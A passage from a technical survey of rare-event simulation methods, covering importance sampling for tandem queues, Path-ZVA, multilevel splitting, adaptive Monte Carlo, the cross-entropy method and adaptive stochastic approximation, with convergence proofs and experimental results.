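Dupuis and colleagues derive this equation from a game. One player chooses the tilt and tries to minimize the second moment. The opponent, a mathematical device with no counterpart in the simulation, chooses how the system moves and tries to maximize it. An Isaacs equation describes the outcome when both play optimally. The opponent can exploit the fixed swap at the edge of the state space where the second queue is empty and wasted services pile up.

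The fixed swap corresponds to $U(x) = \gamma(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, which solves the equation everywhere except at that edge. Instead of an exact solution, Dupuis and colleagues use a subsolution, a function that meets weaker conditions:

- The sum above is at most 1 at every state away from the edges.
- $U$ is at most 0 where the system overflows.
- $U$ does not fall as customers join an empty queue, so that a wasted service has a weight of at most 1.

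The second moment then shrinks at a rate of at least $2U(0)$, apart from a small smoothing error. The analyst therefore looks for a subsolution whose value at the empty system is close to $\gamma$.

Their subsolution has three flat pieces, each of which gives a sampling law. The sampler uses the old swap in most of the state space. In a strip where the second queue is nearly empty, it gives arrivals probability 0.45, services at the first server 0.1 and services at the second 0.45. The second server's probability is the nominal one, so wasted services no longer change the weight. When the whole system is nearly empty, the sampler uses the nominal law. It blends the laws smoothly between regions, which adds almost no computation. The strip's width, measured in customers, has to grow with $B$, and the results got worse when the researchers made it too narrow.

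With 20,000 runs per estimate, the scheme estimated the probability of an overflow at 50 customers as $3.75 \times 10^{-31}$. The exact value is $3.80 \times 10^{-31}$. As $B$ rose from 20 to 50, the probability fell by 19 orders of magnitude, while the relative error stayed between about 3% and 9%. For nine queues in series, the state space was too large for an exact solution. The estimates agreed with a run of ten million replications to within sampling error, but that run used the same algorithm, so this is a weaker check.

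### Approximating the value function from dominant paths

Path-ZVA, the 2018 method of Reijsbergen and colleagues, searches a graph instead of solving the equation for $U$. It applies to systems in which some transitions are much rarer than others, such as machines whose parts seldom break and are quickly repaired. Each transition probability must scale as a power of a small number $\varepsilon$. Repairs typically have exponent 0 and breakages exponent 1, and the exponents add up along a path.

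The dominant paths from a state are the routes to failure with the smallest total power. Path-ZVA finds them with a variant of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. It searches forward from the start until it reaches failure, keeping only states that are no harder to reach than failure. It then works backward, adding up the probabilities of the dominant paths from each state, and uses these sums in place of $v$ in the ideal law. If a run leaves the searched region, the simulator goes back to the nominal law.

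The researchers proved that the relative error of this estimator goes to 0 as $\varepsilon$ goes to 0. A simpler version, which replaces $v$ with $\varepsilon$ raised to the smallest total power, has bounded relative error. Both results require the searched region and its border to be finite.

In one test, a fault-tolerant database had 14.8 billion states, but the search needed only 87 of them and 1,060 neighbours. Two minutes of simulation estimated the fraction of time the system is unavailable to within 0.19%, compared with 8.1% for plain Monte Carlo. For three versions of a smaller system, however, a numerical solver found the failure probability more efficiently than simulation, typically within a second. The solver could not handle a fourth version, which had 2.1 billion states, but Path-ZVA could.

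Reijsbergen and colleagues also tested balanced failure biasing, an older scheme that gives breakages a total probability of 1/2 whenever a repair is also possible. In one system, one type of component was repaired only after two had broken, so the chain moved back and forth between two states many times before it failed. Balanced failure biasing gave each round trip a probability of only 1/4, so it almost never produced the long runs that made up most of the failure probability. Its estimate was $4.1 \times 10^{-10}$ with a margin of 58%, when the true value was $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Path-ZVA first removes such cycles by solving linear equations for where the chain leaves them, and its estimate was correct.

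Path-ZVA works less well when a system is reliable because it has many spare parts rather than because its parts rarely fail. The region it searches is then large, and very many slightly less likely paths can together be more probable than the dominant ones. The user also has to choose $\varepsilon$ and the powers. With $\varepsilon$ just below 1 and very high powers, the sampler concentrates on the single most likely path and can underestimate the failure probability.

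### Copying promising runs

Multilevel splitting makes failures common without changing any transition probabilities. *ARES* (Lukina, Esterle and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard version. The tester defines a series of levels between the start and failure, and simulates $N$ runs until each has reached the first level or ended before it. The fraction that reach it estimates the probability of reaching that level. The tester discards the other runs, copies the successful ones at random until there are $N$ again, and continues from there to the next level. The product of the fractions estimates $\mu$.

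A probability of $10^{-9}$ could be split into nine levels, each with a 10% chance of success. If the stages behaved like independent experiments, 10,000 runs per level would give a relative error of about 9%. That is 90,000 partial runs, whereas plain Monte Carlo needs $10^{11}$ full runs for similar accuracy. The simulator must be able to restart from a saved state, and enough randomness must remain after that point for the copies to diverge.

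The levels are hard to choose, and the value function is again the natural way to define them. If each level is a threshold on $v$ and runs cross the thresholds without jumping past them, every run that reaches the threshold $c$ has the same probability $c of failing, so it doesn't matter which runs the tester copies. With any other measure of progress, runs at the same level can have very different probabilities of failing. In the tandem queue, 15 customers at the first server make an overflow more likely than 15 at the second, because customers at the first server still have to pass through both. Levels based on the total number of customers put these two cases at the same level, so the estimate can depend largely on a few lucky copies.

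Glasserman, Heidelberger and colleagues show in *A large deviations perspective on the efficiency of multilevel splitting* that the levels used in multilevel splitting have to fit the most likely path to the rare event. Even then, the method often fails to be logarithmically efficient.

### The need for a model that can be analysed

All these methods require someone to know a good deal about the system before the first run. Dupuis and colleagues could write down the slopes of their subsolution because a tandem queue has only a few kinds of step and simple boundaries. If the arrival and service rates change at random, there are no explicit formulas and the analyst has to compute the slopes numerically. Path-ZVA needs the probability of every transition in the region it searches. Splitting can treat the simulator as a black box, but it still needs a measure of how close each state is to failure.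 In a driving simulator, the tester has to learn that measure from the runs.

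## Learning the ideal law in batches of runs, 1985 to 2001

The ideal law requires the value function $v$, which a tester can estimate from simulated runs. The tester starts with a rough guess of $v$, simulates a batch of runs from the proposal it implies, and uses the weighted results as a better guess for the next batch. Thomas Booth proposed this for radiation transport in 1985, and his experiments on a two-state problem suggested that the error shrinks exponentially from batch to batch. Kollman proved in 1993 that it does so on finite chains if the batches are large enough. Baggerly, Cox, Kollman and colleagues published the algorithm with further examples in *Adaptive importance sampling on discrete Markov chains* (1999).

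### Adaptive Monte Carlo

Ahamed and colleagues call Booth's method adaptive Monte Carlo. It uses a table $u$ with an estimate of $v(s)$ for every interior state.

1. Start with a positive guess $u_0(s)$ for every interior state.
2. Put the current table $u_n$ into the zero-variance formula in place of $v$. This gives a proposal $q_{u_n}$.
3. Simulate $k$ independent runs under this proposal from every interior state, weighting each reward by the steps up to the one that earned it.
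4. Let $u_{n+1}(s)$ be the average weighted total of the $k$ runs from $s$, and return to step 2.

If the estimate of $v$ at a state fell to 0, the next proposal would never enter that state. To prevent this, Ahamed and colleagues keep the old estimate whenever the new one is 0, and Kollman sets a floor using a known lower bound on $v$.

The five-state machine shows how the table improves. If the first guess is 1 for each of the three interior states, the proposal never ends a run safely but does not otherwise steer it towards failure, and a run from state 1 takes 201 steps on average. Each departure from state 1 multiplies the weight by 0.1, and only one run in 91 fails without returning to state 1. With 15 runs, the estimate of $v(1)$ will usually be less than a tenth of the true value, 1/820. The estimate of $v(3)$ is much better because a tenth of the runs from state 3 fail on their first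 step.

In the second round, state 3 therefore has a far higher estimated value than states 1 and 2, and nearly every run goes straight up. The new estimates are close to 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the values of the crude guess used earlier for this machine. The first is 18% too low, but the runs hardly differ from one another, so the error bar would be close to zero. In the third round, the relative error of a single run is about 7%, as calculated earlier, and averaging 15 runs reduces it to about 2%. Estimates of $v$ improve first near the failure set and then in states farther from it, and the early estimates tend to be too low.

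Kollman tested the algorithm on a chain of four states. Each step has a 1% chance of ending the run and earning 1,000, and otherwise earns 1. A run takes an average of 99 steps before the final one, so the expected total is 1,099 from every state. Kollman started with an estimate of 1 for each state and simulated 15 runs from each state in every round. The first three estimates for one state were 56, 274 and 748. After 50 rounds the estimate was 1098.999991, and after 80 it agreed with the true value to six decimal places.

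The first estimate was 34 of its own standard errors below the true value. The first proposal ends a run immediately with probability 0.83, and such a run contributes only 12. Long runs are rare and have very large weights, which makes the variance infinite. When Kollman repeated the experiment 1,000 times, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time only after about 25 rounds.

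Kollman sped up the algorithm by using each run to update every state it visited, since the part of a run that follows a visit to a state is equivalent to a new run started there. Each run updated a state only once, because using it twice for the same state would introduce a bias. The error then fell by a factor of about 5 per round instead of 1.35.

The other change was to average the newest estimate with earlier ones. Ideally, each round's weight is inversely proportional to the variance of its estimate, but the tester does not know the variances. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, recommend making the weight of round $n$ proportional to $\sqrt{n}$. If the variance of each round's estimate falls like $n^{-y}$ for some $y$ between 0 and 1, the variance of the average is at most 9/8 of what the best weights would give. When the error falls exponentially,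 the last few rounds should get much more weight than this rule gives them.

### Why the error shrinks exponentially

In plain Monte Carlo the variance of a single run never changes, so each further correct digit takes a hundred times as many runs. In adaptive Monte Carlo a better table also lowers the variance of the runs that produce the next table. Meester proved that, once $u$ is close enough to $v$,

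$$\mathrm{Var}_{q_u}(Y) \le M\,\lVert u - v\rVert^2,$$

where $Y$ is the weighted total of one run, $\lVert u-v\rVert$ is the largest error at any state and $M$ is a constant.

The proof compares the weights under $q_u$ with those under the ideal law. At each step the ratio $p/q$ differs from its ideal value by a factor between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$, where $\eta$ is three times the largest error divided by the smallest value of $v$. Over a run of $\tau$ steps these factors multiply to at most $e^{\eta\tau}$. The estimate from one run is therefore off by a fraction of roughly $\eta\tau$, and the square of that fraction is proportional to $\lVert u-v\rVert^2$.

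Averaging $k$ runs divides the variance by $k$. For a table with $d$ states, the expected squared error of the next table is then at most

$$\frac{dM}{k}\,\lVert u_n - v\rVert^2.$$

If $k$ exceeds $dM$, each round multiplies the squared error by a factor below 1 on average. Each extra digit of accuracy then takes a fixed number of rounds, about eight in the basic version of Kollman's example. The proof guaranteed a factor of at most 0.97 for that example, and the observed factor was about 0.55.

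The argument so far applies only to a table already close to $v$. Meester also shows that any table has at least a one in four chance of getting close within two rounds. The estimates are non-negative and have the right mean, so they are unlikely to be extremely large after the first round. If the table is within fixed bounds, a large enough batch gives accurate averages in the second round. Since the chance never drops below one in four, the table keeps getting close to $v$ until the exponential decrease persists.

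When failures are rare, the table has to be very accurate to be "close enough." Meester's bound on the ratios requires the largest error at any state to be less than about a fifth of the smallest value of $v$. If some state has a value of $10^{-9}$, every error in the table has to be below about $2 \times 10^{-10}$, even at states where failure is likely. $M$ also grows with the length of the runs. The theorem therefore guarantees exponential convergence for a given chain, but not that the required batch size stays manageable as failures become rarer.

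### The conditions of the theorem

Kollman's proof covers finite chains. Baggerly, Cox and Picard (2000), in *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling for Markov chains*, extended the result beyond them, and Meester extended it to the discounted rewards described earlier. Meester's theorem has five conditions:

- **Bounded scores.** The rewards and the values $v(s)$ have upper limits, and the discount factors lie between two positive limits.
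- **A uniform chance of scoring.** For some number of steps $m$, the expected reward from finishing within $m$ steps is above a fixed positive amount from every interior state. For a failure probability, this means that the chance of failing within $m$ steps has a positive lower limit.
- **Positive estimates.** The fitted values never fall below some fixed positive number.
- **A stable and exact fit.** Small changes in the simulated averages cause at most proportionally small changes in the fitted function. If the averages are exactly right, the fitted function equals $v$ at every state.
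- **Enough replications.** The number of runs from each starting state is at least some $R_0$, which depends on the problem.

Under these conditions there is a number $\theta > 1$ such that $\theta^n \lVert u_n - v\rVert$ goes to 0 with probability one. The theorem gives no formula for $R_0$ or $\theta$.

The uniform chance of scoring also keeps $v$ above a positive minimum. A finite chain meets this condition whenever it can reach failure from every interior state, but a random walk that can drift arbitrarily far from the failure level does not.

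The exact fit matters most for large problems. When the chain has infinitely many states, the tester cannot simulate from all of them. Meester instead simulates from a finite set of starting states and fits a formula such as

$$u(s) = b_0(s) + \alpha_1 b_1(s) + \dots + \alpha_j b_j(s),$$

where the tester chooses the functions $b_i$ in advance and finds the coefficients $\alpha_i$ by least squares. The theorem thus already covers continuous spaces and fitted functions, provided some choice of coefficients reproduces $v$ exactly. In a table with one entry per state, this is automatic.

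Without an exact fit, even perfect averages produce a function that differs from $v$, so the next proposal has some variance that further rounds cannot remove. The estimates stay unbiased, but their error stops falling exponentially and then falls only at the square-root rate of ordinary simulation, starting from a lower variance. Kollman's method for continuous spaces divides the space into cells, and in a one-dimensional test the standard deviation was inversely proportional to the number of cells.

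Replacing the continuous problem with a finite chain restores exponential convergence, but the estimate converges to the finite chain's probability, which may differ from the original problem's. Kollman did this for a particle crossing a shield 50 times as thick as the average distance between collisions, with a 40% chance of absorption at each collision. The exact probability of getting through is $0.6\,e^{-20}$, or $1.24 \times 10^{-9}$. The estimate for the finite chain was $9.3404460 \times 10^{-10}$, with a margin of error of less than one part in ten million, but this is about a quarter below the exact probability for the shield.

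### A process that keeps approaching its target without converging

Each table depends on the past only through the previous table, so the sequence $u_0, u_1, u_2, \dots$ is a Markov chain. Desai and Glynn (2001), in *A Markov Chain Perspective on Adaptive Monte Carlo Algorithms*, asked whether general theorems about Markov chains could prove that the chain converges. The true $v$ is a fixed point, because a table equal to $v$ gives zero variance and so the next table is also $v$. But the usual theorems would imply that the table reaches $v$ exactly after finitely many rounds, while the algorithm only approaches it.

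They then considered a weaker argument. If the table repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to the fixed point, and its random updates vary continuously with its current value, the table might seem certain to converge.

Desai and Glynn disproved this with an artificial chain, which is not an importance sampler. Its state is a number $x$ whose target is 0. At each step $x$ halves with probability $1 - p(x)$ and jumps to 1 with probability $p(x)$. As $x$ shrinks to 0, so does $p(x)$, but slowly, with $p(2^{-j}) = 1/j$. Long series of halvings bring $x$ arbitrarily close to 0. But the sum $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$ is infinite, so $x$ always jumps to 1 again.

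Meester attributes this to the chain drifting away from its target when it is close. At $x = 2^{-10}$, about 0.001, it has a 10% chance of jumping to 1, so its expected next value is about 0.1, a hundred times its current value. Meester's proof requires a measure of distance from the target that shrinks on average, and he shows that no measure does so near this chain's target. Such a measure does exist if the jump probability $p(2^{-j})$ falls exponentially in $j$. Adaptive Monte Carlo resembles this safer case near $v$. Its variance is at most proportional to the squared error, so halving the error cuts the bound on the chance of a given large jump to a quarter.

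### The tabular cross-entropy method

Adaptive Monte Carlo has to simulate from every state in every round. Three queues with room for 50 customers in total have more than 23,000 states, so 15 runs from each is about 350,000 runs per round. The cross-entropy method avoids this by learning the transition probabilities directly from runs that all begin at the usual starting state.

Reuven Rubinstein was developing the method in 1999 when he introduced it to Pieter-Tjerk de Boer, then a doctoral student at the University of Twente. De Boer, Woudt and van Ommeren (2008) recall in *Improving adaptive importance sampling simulation of Markovian queueing models using non-parametric smoothing* that the method was first used to choose fixed tilts, which proved unsuitable for some simple networks. De Boer, Nicola and Rubinstein (2000) then let the probabilities depend on the state in *Adaptive importance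 sampling simulation of queueing networks*.

The method looks for the proposal closest to the ideal law, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or cross-entropy:

$$D(q^* \,\Vert\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{q^*}\!\left[\log \frac{q^*(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

Only $\log q(x)$ depends on the proposal, and $q^*(x)$ is proportional to $p(x)f(x)$. Minimizing the divergence therefore means maximizing $\mathbb{E}_p[f(x)\log q(x)]$, which the tester can estimate from weighted runs. (Later samplers minimize the same divergence with a neural network in place of the table.)

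For a table, the maximum has a simple formula. Let $w_i$ be the weight of run $i$ under the current proposal and $f_i$ be 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. Let $N_i(s,s')$ be the number of times it moves from $s$ to $s'$, and $N_i(s)$ the number of times it leaves $s$. After $N$ runs, the new probabilities are

$$q_{\text{new}}(s,s') = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^N w_i f_i\, N_i(s,s')}{\sum_{i=1}^N w_i f_i\, N_i(s)}.$$

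Each transition probability is thus its weighted frequency among the failing runs. The tester simulates another batch from the new table and repeats the calculation until the table stops changing noticeably. In the five-state machine with breakages and repairs swapped, every failing run has the same weight, so no weighting is needed. The new chance of a breakage in state 2 is the fraction of the failing runs' departures from state 2 that go up. With enough runs, this fraction approaches the ideal 0.91.

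The first batch has to contain failures, or every sum is 0. De Boer and Nicola, in *Adaptive state-dependent importance sampling simulation of Markovian queueing networks*, start by swapping the arrival and service rates. The swap doesn't have to be efficient as long as it produces overflows. For a network of five queues with feedback, the swap did not work at an overflow level of 50, so they began at a level of 20 and used the learned table to start the higher levels. At a level of 100, the estimate was $3.96 \times 10^{-93}$, with a reported relative error of 0.17%.

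Rarely visited states cause a more serious problem. If a transition should happen on 10% of visits and the batch contains five visits, there is a 59% chance that it never happens. The formula then sets its probability to 0, so later batches can never include it and the estimate omits every failing run that uses it. Ahamed and colleagues keep the previous probability in such cases. De Boer and Nicola combine observations from neighbouring states until there are enough visits and every necessary transition has a positive probability.

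They tested the method on four queues in series with nearly equal service rates, where the fixed swap works badly. With 100,000 runs in the last round, the relative error rose only from 0.26% to 0.82% as the overflow level went from 25 to 200, although the probability fell from about $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-74}$. An exact value was available only for level 25, and the estimate there was 0.7% too low, which is 2.6 times the reported error. Estimates from the early rounds were typically too low, as in adaptive Monte Carlo.

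The two methods converge differently, however. Under the ideal law, every run gives exactly $v(s)$, so adaptive Monte Carlo reproduces a perfect table. Cross-entropy estimates frequencies, which stay random even under the ideal law. For example, an estimate of the 0.91 probability in state 2 of the five-state machine would have a standard error of about 0.03 after a hundred visits. With a fixed batch size, the cross-entropy table therefore keeps fluctuating, and its error cannot shrink exponentially.

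Larger batches help more than they do in plain simulation. The variance of the final estimate is inversely proportional both to the number of runs in the last round and to the number in the round before, which determined the table. If both rounds have $N$ runs, the variance falls like $1/N^2$ and the relative error like $1/N$. De Boer and Nicola observed this when they raised the batch size from 10,000 to 100,000. The error fell by a factor of about $\sqrt{10}$ at first, and by a factor of 10 in total once the new table was used.

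This gain disappeared when they smoothed the table with splines, which are curves made of joined polynomials. With 10,000 runs per round, smoothing removed noise and almost halved the error. With 100,000 runs, the smoothed table did worse than the raw one because the splines could not follow the sharp changes near an empty queue. De Boer and Nicola showed convergence only by experiment and left a proof to future work.

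### A condition for logarithmic efficiency

Ridder (2010), in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems*, proposed a condition under which the learned sampler is logarithmically efficient. The paper proves that the cross-entropy formula gives the zero-variance law when exact expectations replace sample sums. For a family of increasingly rare events, the condition is that the divergence $D(q^*\Vert \hat q)$ between the ideal law and the learned sampler $\hat q$ stays between two positive constants. The upper bound can be relaxed to let the divergence grow, provided it grows more slowly than $\log(1/\mu)$.

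Ridder tested this on a single queue with an arrival rate of 0.8 and a service rate of 1. After ten rounds of updates, 1,000 runs were enough to estimate overflow probabilities at levels from 10 to 250. The results were consistent with logarithmic efficiency, and the relative error even appeared to stay bounded.

The proof has a gap, though, because a bound on the divergence does not bound the second moment of the estimate. Let $L = q^*(x)/\hat q(x)$. The divergence is the average of $\log L$ under the ideal law, while the second moment divided by $\mu^2$ is the average of $L$ under the same law. Suppose one failure mode accounts for 1% of the failure probability and the sampler produces it $e^{100}$ times less often than the ideal law would. This mode adds only $0.01 \times 100 = 1$ to the divergence, but it multiplies the number of runs needed by at least $0.01\,e^{100}$, or about $10^{41}$.

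The same construction works for a family of events. If the neglected mode has a share of $1/B$ and the sampler produces it $e^B$ times too rarely, the divergence stays near 1 while the average of $L$ grows exponentially in $B$. Logarithmic efficiency requires the logarithm of the average of $L$ to grow more slowly than $\log(1/\mu)$, which is a stronger condition than Ridder's. The difference does not appear in the single queue because it has only one way to overflow.

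## Updating the sampler after every step, 2006

The batch methods keep the proposal fixed until every run in a set has ended, so a single run that never ends can stall them. In 2006 Ahamed and colleagues published Adaptive Stochastic Approximation (ASA), an algorithm that corrects both the value table and the proposal after every step of one continuing simulation. ASA solves the Bellman equation by stochastic approximation, a general technique for solving equations with noisy terms by making many partial corrections.

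### One step of the algorithm

ASA stores an estimate $u(s)$ of the value of every interior state and a sampling probability $q(s,s')$ for every transition. The tester chooses positive starting values for $u$, a step size $a$ between 0 and 1, and a very small floor $\delta$. The proposal can start as the nominal law. From the current state $s$, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Draw the next state $s'$ from $q(s,\cdot)$.
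2. Move $u(s)$ a fraction $a$ of the way towards a weighted target:

$$u(s) \leftarrow (1-a)\,u(s) + a\,\frac{p(s,s')}{q(s,s')}\bigl[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,\bigr].$$

3. Use the new $u(s)$ to recompute the probability of the transition just taken:

$$\tilde q(s,s') = \max\left\{\frac{p(s,s')\,[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,]}{u(s)},\ \delta\right\}.$$

4. Rescale the probabilities of all transitions out of $s$ so that they sum to one.
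5. Continue from $s'$. If $s'$ is terminal, restart from an interior state drawn from a fixed distribution.

Apart from the importance weight, the second step is a standard temporal-difference (TD) update, which corrects the value of one state towards the reward plus the value of the next state. The third step uses the formula for the ideal law with $u$ in place of $v$.

Suppose that in the five-state machine every $u(s)$ starts at 0.1, the proposal starts as the nominal law and $a = 0.5$. The first run steps from state 1 to state 0 and ends safely. The target is 0, so $u(1)$ falls to 0.05, and the probability of this step falls from 0.9 to the floor. After rescaling, the machine almost always moves from state 1 to state 2. The next run therefore moves from 1 to 2, with weight 0.1 and target $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, which lowers $u(1)$ to 0.03. If it then steps back from 2 to 1, the target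 is 0.03 and $u(2)$ becomes 0.065. The probability of stepping down from state 2 is now $0.9 \times 0.03/0.065 = 0.415$ before rescaling, and the probability of stepping up is still 0.1. Rescaling raises the probability of stepping up to 0.19.

ASA made these corrections before any simulation had reached a failure. Safe endings lower the values of nearby states, while states not yet reached keep their high starting values. The proposal then favours the unexplored states, so the simulation eventually reaches the failure set.

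### Why one-step weights are enough

For any proposal that can produce every nominal transition, the average target is

$$\sum_{s'} q(s,s')\,\frac{p(s,s')}{q(s,s')}\bigl[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,\bigr] = \sum_{s'} p(s,s')\,\bigl[\,r(s,s') + u(s')\,\bigr].$$

This is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and it does not depend on the proposal. The batch methods need a product of ratios because they use the actual outcome of the rest of the run. ASA uses the stored value $u(s')$ instead, so it needs to correct only one step, and mismatches cannot compound over a long run.

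The disadvantage is that ASA's estimate is the table entry $u(s_0)$ itself. An error in $u(s')$ passes directly into $u(s)$, so besides adding variance, it biases the estimate until the table has converged. A tester who wants an unbiased estimate can freeze the learned proposal and use it for a new set of weighted runs.

Once the table is right, every step from a state $s$ gives the same target, $v(s)$, because under the ideal law the step's weight cancels the value of the state it leads to. In state 3 of the machine, the target is $0.111 \times 1$ for a step up and $9.1 \times 1/82$ for a step down. Both equal 0.111, the true value of state 3, so neither step changes the table.

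### The proof of convergence

Write $F(u)$ for the table of average targets, whose entry at $s$ is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Each ASA update is then

$$u(s) \leftarrow u(s) + a\,\bigl[F(u)(s) - u(s) + \text{noise}\bigr],$$

where the noise has mean zero. $F$ depends on the nominal law but not on the proposal. The proposal therefore affects the size of the noise and how often each state gets an update, but not the table's destination. Ahamed and colleagues remark that this independence may seem surprising.

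The main step of the proof is that $F$ is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two tables closer together. The distance has to be chosen with care. From state 2 of the machine both possible next states are interior, so if all three values are too high by the same amount, applying $F$ does not reduce the error at state 2 at all. The proof therefore divides the error at each state by a positive number $\omega(s)$ before taking the maximum:

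$$\lVert u - v\rVert_\omega = \max_s \frac{|u(s)-v(s)|}{\omega(s)}.$$

Every run eventually ends, so there are numbers $\omega(s)$ and a factor $\alpha < 1$ such that the sum of $p(s,s')\,\omega(s')$ over interior states $s'$ equals $\alpha\,\omega(s)$. Applying $F$ then multiplies the distance from $v$ by at most $\alpha$. For the machine, $\omega = (0.24,\ 1,\ 2.12)$ gives $\alpha = 0.42$.

A contraction alone would be enough for the proof if ASA updated every state at once without noise. Because it doesn't, the proof relies on theorems from *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning* (1994). Tsitsiklis developed them for Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each state. The theorems allow an algorithm to update one entry at a time, even if the choice of entry depends on earlier results. In ASA it does, because the next state is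 drawn from the current proposal, which is learned from earlier steps.

The convergence theorem applies to chains with finitely many states that can reach a terminal state from every interior state. The restarts must also give the simulation a chance of visiting every interior state. The step sizes $a_n$ have to satisfy

$$\sum_n a_n = \infty, \qquad \sum_n a_n^2 < \infty.$$

The first condition lets the table's values move as far as necessary, and the second makes the noise average out. Finally, the weights $p/q$ must stay below some fixed bound, which is the purpose of the floor $\delta$. The floor also keeps every transition possible, so one unlucky early estimate cannot permanently remove a route to failure.

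Under these conditions $u$ converges to $v$ with probability one. The proposal converges to a floored version of the ideal law:

$$\hat q(s,s') = \frac{\max\{q^*(s,s'),\,\delta\}}{\sum_z \max\{q^*(s,z),\,\delta\}}.$$

The two laws agree at states where every ideal probability is above $\delta$. For a failure probability, they always differ at states one step from a safe ending, because the ideal law never takes that step. The simulation therefore sometimes ends safely, and each time the estimate at the last state before the ending is multiplied by $1-a$. When $\delta$ is tiny this rarely happens, and slightly higher targets for the other transitions compensate for it.

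### A constant step size

In practice Ahamed and colleagues mostly kept the step size $a$ constant. For that case they proved the weaker result that, if $a$ is small enough, the long-run average of $\lVert u - v\rVert^2$ is at most a constant times $a$. The influence of the starting values decays exponentially, but an error caused by noise remains.

For rare failures the bound is almost useless because it limits the absolute error. In one of the researchers' examples the true probability is $2.87 \times 10^{-25}$, so an estimate within 10% has a squared error below $8 \times 10^{-52}$. Unless the unknown constant is extremely small, the theorem can guarantee that accuracy only if the step size is about that small too, and learning would then take impractically long. The researchers acknowledge that for rare events the bound is "of little value" at the larger step sizes that worked best in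 their experiments.

They conclude that the bound is very conservative. This may be because a general theorem about stochastic approximation has to allow for noise that persists near the solution. Noise vanishes under the ideal law, so ASA's noise shrinks as its table improves, apart from the small effect of the floor. ASA might therefore converge exponentially, like the batch method, but Frank notes in a master's thesis at McGill University that the 2006 paper does not discuss when ASA could match the batch method's rate.

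Later work showed that TD methods can estimate a tiny probability with small relative error. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) analyzes least-squares TD, which estimates transition frequencies from short simulations and then solves the Bellman equation with them. The simulations follow the nominal law but start from states throughout the space. The paper proves that the number of transitions needed for a fixed relative error grows no faster than $n^3$ in the number of states $n$, even when plain Monte Carlo needs exponentially many. The proof requires that steps of ordinary probability connect all the states and that long jumps are rare. A route to failure can then be extremely unlikely even though each of its steps is easy to observe.

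Cheng and Weare found that the error depended heavily on the choice of starting states. It grew exponentially when they drew those states from the chain's long-run distribution, under which the chain seldom visits the states in between. With 80 states, the equations usually had no solution. Their theorem does not cover methods that update after each step, as ASA does. Cheng and Weare warn that such methods converge very slowly when the event takes a long time to occur.

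### Experiments with the step size

Ahamed and colleagues tested ASA on the tandem queue, with an arrival probability of 0.04 and a service probability of 0.48 at each server. A run starts with one customer, and $N$ is the overflow level. They took the example and the exact values for comparison from de Boer's *Analysis and Efficient Simulation of Queueing Models of Telecommunication Systems* (2000). They initialized every value to 0.1 and the proposal to the nominal law.

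The experiment for $N = 25$ used 200 runs of 300,000 transitions for each step size. In the two decreasing schedules, the step size stayed constant for the first 100,000 transitions and then shrank in proportion to $n^{-3/4}$. The true probability is 2.87 in the units of the table.

| Step size $a$ | Estimate ($\times 10^{-25}$) | 95% margin ($\times 10^{-25}$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.15 | 0.025 |
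| 0.2 | 2.87 | 0.000017 |
| 0.5 | 2.87 | 0.000017 |
| 0.7 | 2.87 | 0.000057 |
| 0.9 | 2.87 | 0.017 |
| 0.98 | 2.69 | 1.4 |
| 0.9, then decreasing | 2.87 | 0.0052 |
| 0.98, then decreasing | 2.13 | 0.11 |

The margins are in the same units as the estimates, not percentages, so at $a = 0.5$ the margin is about 0.0006% of the estimate. There is one percent sign in the paper's text, beside a result for a larger network, but it looks like a mistake because a later calculation uses a margin from the same table as an absolute amount.

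With a step size of 0.1, the estimate is 45% too high because the starting value still affects it. An update with step size $a$ multiplies an entry by at least $1-a$. Lowering an entry from 0.1 to $2.87 \times 10^{-25}$ therefore takes at least 78 updates when $a = 0.5$ and more than 500 when $a = 0.1$. In practice it takes many more, because the targets come from neighbouring entries that also start too high.

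Very large steps cause the opposite error. When $a$ is close to 1, each estimate is close to its latest target. The proposal mostly picks transitions that it has made more likely, and these have small weights, so the estimate is usually too low. Occasionally a transition with a large weight makes the estimate jump. Later reductions in the step size suppress these jumps but also slow the recovery from low values. This is why the estimate in the last row is 26% too low.

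The margins in the first and last rows are far too narrow to include the true value. Repeating the whole experiment 200 times measures only how much the final values vary, and all 200 repetitions share the same bias. Ahamed and colleagues chose the number of transitions by looking at when the estimates levelled off. They also describe a rule for stopping once the estimate has varied by less than 1% over 1,000 transitions.

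### Comparison with the batch methods

The researchers then compared ASA, with $a = 0.5$, with basic versions of adaptive Monte Carlo and the tabular cross-entropy method. All three started from the nominal law. At $N = 5$, each reached the true probability, $2.17 \times 10^{-4}$, in under a second, though cross-entropy needed 10,000 runs per round. With 1,000 runs per round, cross-entropy met the stopping rule but gave the wrong value, $1.7 \times 10^{-4}$.

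At $N = 12$ the failure probability is $1.47 \times 10^{-11}$. ASA estimated it correctly in 0.47 seconds, while neither batch method produced an answer in two hours. Cross-entropy learns only from runs that fail, and on average only one in 68 billion nominal runs does. It completed 385 million runs in the two hours, and none failed.

Adaptive Monte Carlo failed in a different way. Almost every run in its first round ended with an empty system, so the second proposal prevented the system from emptying but did not steer runs towards an overflow. The first run of the second round had still not finished after two hours and 8.9 billion transitions. ASA would have changed its proposal at each of those transitions.

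The batch methods did much better when they started from a proposal under which the queues tend to grow. ASA still started from the nominal law. The table shows the computing times in seconds.

| $N$ | True probability | ASA | Adaptive Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $1.47 \times 10^{-11}$ | 0.47 | 0.08 | 1.06 |
| 50 | $6.03 \times 10^{-52}$ | 36 | 9.5 | wrong value after 3,600 |
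| 100 | $1.33 \times 10^{-105}$ | 193 | 306 | none after 7,200 |
| 150 | $2.19 \times 10^{-159}$ | 612 | 2,825 | none after 7,200 |

Adaptive Monte Carlo was faster on the smaller problems and ASA on the larger ones. Much of ASA's advantage at $N = 12$ therefore came from not needing a good first proposal. This is useful when testing a system nobody has analysed, because the tester may not know how to make failures common.

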